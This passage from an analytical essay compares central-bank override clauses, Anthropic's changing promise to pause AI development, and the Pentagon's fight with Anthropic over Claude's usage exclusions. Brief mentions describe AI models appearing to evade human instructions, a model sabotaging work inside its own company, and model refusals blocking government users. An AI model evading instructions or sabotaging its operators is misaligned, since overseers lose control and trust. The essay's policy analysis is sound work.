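| 2 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% below normal | 9.67 |
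| No override possible | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% below normal | 11.05 |

An override cost of 2 gives nearly all the low inflation of the strict banker and nearly all the emergency relief of the free override. Without an override, no choice of banker does as well, since even the best possible δ leaves an average loss of about 10.5.

Other economists also treat commitment as a matter of degree. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then, with a fixed probability, gives in to the temptation to break it. In Lohmann's model, the size of the shock determines whether the government overrides the central bank. Her model is more useful if the aim is to lift a limit only in emergencies.

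### A price of 20

The same logic applies to any limit a principal can lift. The following example is invented, and its units could be money or anything else the principal values.

A real emergency comes once in ten years, and lifting the limit then gains 100. Twice a year, the principal is tempted to lift it for an apparent gain of less than 20, but would actually lose 15 by doing so. He lifts the limit whenever the gain he sees is larger than the penalty for lifting it.

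With a free override, he yields to every temptation and loses 30 a year. He also gains 100 in an emergency every ten years, or 10 a year, so his net loss is 20 a year. If he loses 20 each time he lifts the limit, no temptation is worth that loss. He still lifts it in the emergency, for a net gain of 80, or 8 a year. With no override, he gains and loses nothing.

The best price in this example is the lowest one that stops him from giving in to the temptations. At a price of 50, the yearly result falls to +5, and above 100 he would leave the limit in place even in a real emergency. Someone who expects frequent temptations and few emergencies may therefore set the price too high.

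In the example, the principal bears the penalty for an override. With central banks, much of the penalty is embarrassment to ministers, and the country may keep nearly all the benefit of a justified override. But even a large penalty does not restrain a minister who does not mind the embarrassment or expects to leave office before it arrives.

### A forged emergency

Now suppose that once every five years someone convinces the principal that a fake emergency is real. People sometimes impersonate a principal or persuade one. Lifting the limit for a fake emergency loses 200.

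| Yearly result | Free override | Override costing 20 | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| Ordinary temptations | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Without fakes** | **−20** | **+8** | **0** |
| Faked emergencies | −40 | −44 | 0 |
| **With fakes** | **−60** | **−36** | **0** |

The price does not protect against fake emergencies. The principal willingly pays 20 each time he falls for one, because he thinks he is about to gain 100, and these payments add 4 a year to the losses from fakes. A higher price would not help either, because any price that stopped him in a fake emergency would also stop him in the real one it imitates.

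A penalty for overriding therefore deters a government when the temptation is weak, but not when a convincing fake shock has fooled it. This problem cannot arise in Lohmann's model, because the government sees the true shock before it decides. With the numbers above, allowing an override with a penalty of 20 is better than allowing none only if fakes succeed less than about once in 27 years.

Athey and Atkeson study a case closer to this one, in which only the central bank knows the state of the economy. They find that the best amount of discretion shrinks as the temptation to cause surprise inflation grows. When the temptation is severe enough, no discretion is best, and a simple legal cap on inflation works as well as any more elaborate scheme. An absolute limit is therefore sometimes the right choice, mainly where nobody can check whether a claimed emergency is real.

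### Delay, publicity and second signatures

A principal who wants to keep an override has to make fake emergencies easier to detect. In the example, even a check with no drawbacks in a real emergency would have to catch more than four in five fakes to make the override worth having, and real checks do have some drawbacks.

**Delay** gives people time to call the supposed sender, look at other evidence or calm down. None of the four central-bank clauses imposes a waiting period once the government has decided, although Australia's requires an attempt to agree first. A few days' delay in monetary policy would usually do little harm, because interest rates take many months to affect the economy. Waiting could do more harm during a bank run, and the nuclear commanders who had fifteen minutes' warning could not have waited at all. Suppose a delay catches nine out of ten fakes but does 30 units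 of harm in each real emergency. The yearly result then rises from −36 to +0.6. If the delay does more than 36 units of harm in each emergency, the override is no longer worth having.

**Publicity** brings in people who may know that the story is false. It also makes a principal reluctant to use a pretext he knows is weak. But it often comes after the government has acted, so it limits the damage rather than preventing it. A British Treasury deceived by a forged crisis could direct the bank that same day, and Parliament would have up to 28 days, or longer if a recess intervened, to examine the evidence and let the order lapse. With the invented numbers, if publicity caught no fakes beforehand, it would have to reduce the loss from each one from 200 to less than 20.

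Publicity can do harm in some emergencies. If a government announces that it is rescuing the financial system, depositors may panic. Canadian law therefore lets the central bank delay the notice it must publish about its own emergency purchases. The notice says that the governor sees severe stress in the markets, and the bank has to publish it only once he believes it will not add materially to that stress. In New Zealand the minister may delay publishing a foreign-exchange direction if publication would hinder the bank, but has to reconsider the delay at least once a year. These exceptions are reasonable, but a forger could exploit them by claiming that the matter is too sensitive to discuss with anyone. Neither country applies them to the main override, which the government must always publish.

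A second signature helps only if the signatories check separately. In Canada the minister needs the cabinet's approval and must consult the governor first. The governor has his own economists and can say whether the crisis is real. Suppose each of two signatories falls for three fakes in ten. If they judge independently, both fall for only nine in a hundred, and the yearly result is about +4. If the second relies on the same forged report as the first, three in ten still get through, and the result is about −5.

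The second signatory can also refuse a genuine request or be unavailable when it arrives. If each of the two wrongly rejects one real emergency in ten, the yearly gain falls from about 4 to 2.5. The principal can name deputies to reduce that risk, but each deputy is another person a forger can try to deceive.

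## Anthropic's promise to pause and what competition did to it

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to stop building more powerful AI whenever its safety measures fell behind. This was a permission limit, since the company would still have had the computers, staff and money to carry on. Anthropic had written the rule itself and could rewrite it, whereas a minister who wanted an exception to a central bank's limits had to answer to the parliament that wrote them. In February 2026 Anthropic made the promise depend on what its competitors do.

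### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels the American government uses for dangerous biological materials. Each level described what a model could do and what precautions that required. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

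Anthropic promised to pause training, delay the release, or both if a model's abilities got ahead of the precautions. It planned to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a test gave an early warning and the precautions were not ready, training would stop while staff examined the risk. If they decided that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training; otherwise it would stay paused.

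Anthropic based a model's level on its underlying knowledge and did not lower the level for trained refusals. It reasoned that a thief with the weights could almost certainly fine-tune the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Competitors' behaviour did not excuse Anthropic from its promise to pause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, it said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

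### How Anthropic could change it

The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The board did not need the Trust's agreement, but it had to publish any change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments and explaining itself in public as far as possible.

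This was close to the British override clause for the Bank of England, except that no legislature could end Anthropic's emergency measures.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, contained a broader exception. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It had explicitly ruled out this reasoning a year earlier. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

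A smaller change in the same version lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of the policy's history that the short interval had led to rushed work. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic could make the change because it writes its own rules, whereas an ordinary company that missed a regulator's deadline could not extend it.

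In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Some readers had never believed this commitment, and one critical post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and predicted that Anthropic would not pause to wait for sufficient safeguards.

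### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

The remaining part of the promise to delay is in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations.

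In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This obligation ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy does not define a significant lead, so Anthropic has to judge for itself.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

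Neither situation covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when the temptation to hurry is greatest. The first situation may also be rare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | What competitors' behaviour can change |
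|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever precautions lag behind a model's abilities | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | When a model in training needs security measures that are not in place | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it clearly leads, or when all close competitors have strong safeguards | Whether the promise applies at all |
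| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

The last row comes from the July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April, after readers found version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic first added wording about other pauses and called the addition a clarification. A company that says it would strongly consider something has promised very little, though a later refusal would be a bit more awkward to explain.

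In July Anthropic also adjusted the threshold for highly capable models. A model does not cross it if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic argued that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic acceleration. The promise to delay applies only above that threshold, so a technical change to the definition also changes when it applies.

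Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Such goals can still lead to work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its own classifiers. But that goal never required Anthropic to hold back a product, so competition gave the company little reason to abandon it.

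### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to add precautions and the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also falls behind and, Anthropic argues, loses the ability to do useful safety research and influence the others. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

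GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a threshold had been crossed could require Anthropic to take expensive precautions or pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. Softer consequences may lead to more honest reports. Any limit that depends on a warning sign has the same problem if the people who judge whether the sign has appeared also bear the burden of responding to it.

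Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible.

A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one. The early documents support him. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted that line when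 it reported that Anthropic had dropped the commitment. Karnofsky is right that the board always had the power to make the change, and a footnote had said so fairly plainly since October 2024. But someone who relied on the 2023 text had good reason to think that competitors' recklessness would not excuse Anthropic from pausing.

Whether the argument from competition is correct depends partly on the kind of danger. If a criminal wants help with a weapon and either of two companies' models would give it, a pause by one company achieves almost nothing, because he can use the other's model. A pause achieves more when the danger is that a model sabotages work inside the company that runs it. Suppose each company's model has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that way. Together the two create a risk of about 4% a year, and a pause by one company cuts it to 2%, even if the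 other changes nothing. Anthropic's policy covers both kinds of danger, but the argument that its own models add little is much stronger for the first.

The claim that a company loses its influence by slowing down is also open to doubt. Amodei writes, in an essay that the AI blogger thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that other companies take more interest in a responsible practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. According to thezvi, Amodei also admits that a company can set an example from second place. Yet Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company commented in autumn 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". His list of complaints, which includes version 3.0, appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If other developers copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy its decision to make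 a promise conditional.

### Who pays and who decides

Anthropic's promise was weak because the company could withdraw it and had a financial reason to do so. By pausing, Anthropic would lose sales and part of its lead, while most of the benefit would go to people outside the company. To end the promise, it needed a proposal from its executives, a board vote, consultation with the Trust and a public notice. Since version 3.0, it has been able to publish that notice on the day the change takes effect.

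The main penalty for lifting the limit was embarrassment, as it is for a minister who overrules a central bank. But a minister overrules the bank during a particular dispute, when everyone can see what he wants to avoid. Anthropic rewrote its promise before it had to choose between breaking it and falling behind a reckless competitor. It would probably have lost far more support among staff, customers and officials if it had dropped the promise with a finished, dangerous model waiting for release. A company that can foresee a burdensome obligation can avoid most of the embarrassment by amending the rule early.

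Keeping the promise also gets harder as a race gets closer, while lifting it stays about as easy as before. The company faces the choice again with each new model. A government can also demand that a company lift its limits.

OpenAI and Google have also loosened their own rules. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its models for "military and warfare". The new text kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons, which left room for other military work. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google replaced that list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and two of its executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI.

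OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the closest parallel to Anthropic's policy. The December 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. As with Anthropic's changes, no outsider had to agree to these revisions.

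### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic still chose to delay a model later. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions, and said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

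Anthropic had also accepted an earlier delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These delays count against the view that competition always wins, because a company in a close race seems to have accepted real disadvantages twice in one year.

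They are weaker evidence that a limit set in advance would hold. Amodei described the postponement as Anthropic's decision rather than a requirement of its policy. The policy may have played some part, since Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of it before its shares began trading that month. But a voluntary delay shows what the current leadership is willing to do given what it would have to give up now, and people want a binding limit for the time when the leadership is unwilling.

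A pause that follows an accident would be even weaker evidence. After an accident, customers, employees and officials all want caution, so a company loses less than usual by stopping and risks more by carrying on. A limit set in advance has to hold when nothing has gone wrong and a competitor has just released a better model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so it is better evidence than a reaction to one would be. But WPXI notes that public pressure had grown in the preceding months, after several cases in which AI models appeared to evade human instructions.

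It is also hard to tell how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches adds that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Anthropic also kept releasing commercial products, including new models ten days before its shares began trading.

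### Would auditors or a law make the promise harder to lift?

Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders did not see the original date, will not see when training starts, and have no say in when the safety work is good enough. The same objection applies to a rule Anthropic announced at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

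Outside reviewers could help with this. Under version 3.0, they must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the reviewers and has been able to request a review itself. However, the reviewers can only comment, while the chief executive and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead.

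The policy does require both the board and the Trust to approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. This gives the Trust a veto over the use of the argument from competition. But the Trust has no veto over changes to the policy, so the board could remove this power by amending the policy, and would only have to consult the Trust first.

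Auditing a company against its own policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures. Such a reviewer could have caught the three-day delay in testing but would have had nothing to report about version 3.0, because the company followed its procedure for changing the rules.

Existing law mostly punishes false statements. Anthropic mentioned its delay in October 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, and since a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. The prospectus did not require it to keep waiting. California's SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons.

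A law that gave someone outside Anthropic the power to refuse would do much more to make the limit hard to lift. Amodei has proposed one, which Mathur describes as having government agencies or licensed testers examine new models. Regulators could block a commercial release or even internal training if they judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic would then need the consent of a body that does not share its losses from a delay. Its American competitors would face the same rule, which would answer much of the argument from competition. The law would not bind Chinese developers, though, and Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

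Companies can also try to weaken a law before it passes. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked in the autumn of 2026. According to thezvi, the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill at all. Calvin objected that the government would have to meet an enormously high standard to block a model. Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms at length, and in his November essay he opposed letting federal law broadly override state laws. If Congress passed a law like the one he proposes, Anthropic's board could no longer lift the limit by itself. The company would have to persuade the regulator, or persuade Congress to change the law for its competitors as well.

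## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its limits on Claude

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker promise to pause took effect, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic's board could loosen the promise to pause on its own, but Hegseth needed Anthropic's agreement to remove the limits, and Anthropic refused. The government then tried to shut the company out of federal work and bought AI elsewhere.

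### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

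Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the department. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering, but never the two excluded uses. At first the department did not regard the exclusions as a security problem. After 18 months of vetting, one of its agencies cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects while the exclusions were in force.

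In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department now wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that applied to all its competitors.

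### Limits on paper and limits in the model

Both sides spoke of Anthropic's restrictions, but the word covered several layers, and different parties could lift them.

| Layer | Effect on Claude Gov | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Bound users to the usage policy | Anthropic and its customer together |
| Usage policy | Listed the excluded uses | Anthropic |
| Monitoring | Gave requests risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing | Nothing to lift |
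| Trained behaviour | Influenced which requests the model refused | Anthropic, by training a new model that the department would then have to install |

The two exclusions belonged to the first two layers. Judge Lin found that the military's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. An official who asked Claude Gov to help track Americans would have broken an agreement, but Anthropic could not have seen the request or blocked it. The model might still have refused because of its training.

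The ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

The department had reason to fight hard to remove the exclusions even if it could have ignored them unobserved. Officials and contractors usually follow the terms they have signed, and a department that broke them would depend on an offended supplier for its next model. In *AI #158*, thezvi doubts that the wording mattered much, because a contract would not have stopped the government in a real national security emergency.

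### The deadline of 27 February

Since December, Amodei had been exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

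He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the exclusions. He said the designation would stop Anthropic from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

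On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth then issued an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban the government later conceded he had no legal authority to impose.

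Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. Judge Lin reviewed one of these designations, and the analysis behind it was a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March. Anthropic received letters about both designations on 4 March, but it told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the underlying determinations until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That day the press published an internal message in which Amodei had accused the department and OpenAI of lying about the dispute. The two sides did not reach a deal.

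### The department's argument

The department argued that a supplier forbidding certain missions takes decisions away from people who answer to the public. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts determine what he may lawfully order, but nobody elects Anthropic's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

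The department also argued that it could not risk waiting for a supplier's permission. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to an exclusion. Even if Anthropic always said yes, a commander with a few minutes to answer an attack might not be able to reach the company. A refusal by the model itself could be worse, because there might be no one who could overrule it in time.

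The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can endanger an operation even without intending sabotage.

The argument about time is strong for missile defense, where it resembles the case for moving nuclear cores closer to the bombers. It is much weaker for mass surveillance, which rarely requires a decision within minutes. It also applies more to trained refusals than to exclusions in a contract, because a clause cannot stop a missile battery from firing.

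### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to control them. Amodei told the department that the company had learned this from training and testing the model. He deferred to the department's expertise in military operations but said Anthropic understood how its own models failed. The people wrongly attacked would bear the consequences of an unreliable weapon, even if a customer were willing to accept one.

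Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, the law may let officials collect scattered records about a person because nobody used to have time to read them all together. If AI can combine such records for millions of people, the surveillance may be lawful and still do great harm, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

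Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at a court hearing in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. A supplier has little veto power if its customer can leave, but leaving takes months once other software depends on the model, and the department might have to fight in the meantime.

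An override like the one the Canadian government has over its central bank might have met some of both sides' concerns. The secretary could have suspended an exclusion by written order, for a stated period and with notice to Congress. Commanders would not have needed to call Anthropic, and each exception would have left a record. This would not have satisfied Hegseth's January rule, which left no exclusions to override. It also would not have addressed Anthropic's concern about reliability, because an order does not make a model more accurate.

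### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. On 26 March Judge Lin issued an injunction that suspended the February directives and one of the designations but left the department free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

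In her ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin examined the main fear in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. After Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot read the department's requests, change the model or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the department and outside cloud providers test every new model before it goes into service. Judge Lin concluded that the department had misunderstood the technology.

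The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over how it trains its models and on the possibility that it could supply updates.

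The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority's reasoning ran roughly as follows:

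1. Claude had refused some requests from government users.
2. Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.
3. Anthropic could therefore enforce an exclusion by training a model to refuse.
4. If such a model supported a defence system, the system might fail when soldiers needed it.

Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the department's concern, including its warning about loss of life, was reasonable. The court did not have to find that Anthropic would enforce restrictions this way.

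The evidence for the first two steps looks weak given Judge Lin's account. The refusals appear to have happened at the CDC, which was not using Claude Gov. The disagreement about the operation seems to come from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. Amodei had told the department before the February directives that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

The third step is a prediction about future models. The worry has some basis, since tests can miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to any company that trains models for the military, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

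| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | "Any person" (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
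| What happens to the designation? | The court set it aside | It remains in force |

The two courts could reach opposite results on the designations because the laws differ. Their findings on free speech and fair procedure are harder to reconcile, since both courts judged what the same government did in the same few days.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She argued that Congress had meant the law to stop sabotage and deception, and that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review similarly argues that, under the majority's reading, an ordinary software company could count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying.

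On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Foretek reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

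The surviving designation lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

### Replacing the delegate

The exclusions survived the pressure because the department could not remove them without Anthropic's agreement. Refusing was a serious commercial risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage, and the appeals majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller company with one large government customer might have given in.

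The government also never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it could have forced the company to drop the exclusions. An order under the Act might have replaced the contract term in a day. Changing Claude's trained behaviour would have been harder, because the government would have needed Anthropic's staff to train another model.

The department found it easier to change suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract with it on the evening of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. According to thezvi, the department let OpenAI choose its own technical safeguards and refuse requests, and made concessions on surveillance. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in his leaked message. OpenAI deferred to the government on the use of its models in military operations. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* cites a CNBC report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's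 chief executive, told employees they "don't get to weigh in" on particular strikes.

Google also signed a Pentagon contract, even though 600 employees had urged it not to give in. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* relays the view of Andreas Kirsch, a critic of the deal, that its wording is loose enough for the Pentagon to do whatever it wants. These descriptions are brief and come largely from critics, so it is unclear how much either company could refuse in practice. If thezvi is right about OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted the kind of refusals from OpenAI that it later cited as a danger in Anthropic.

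A principal can get round both permission limits and capability limits by replacing the delegate. If it would take a year to teach one model a missing subject but a month to switch to a model that already knows it, the limit delays the principal by a month. In practice, then, a limit is no harder to undo than the delegate is to replace.

How hard it is to replace a delegate depends on who else is available. The Air Force could get atomic bombs only from the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Commission's custody was a real obstacle. The Defense Department could choose from several AI companies. It still had to remove Claude from its systems, for which it allowed 180 days, and its contractors had to rebuild software that relied on Claude. Replacement is also a crude way to lift a limit, because the principal loses everything else the old delegate offered and takes on the new one's limits.

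In February the government said it would never do business with Anthropic again. Anthropic became harder to replace in April, when it announced Mythos, a model its competitors had no equivalent to, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

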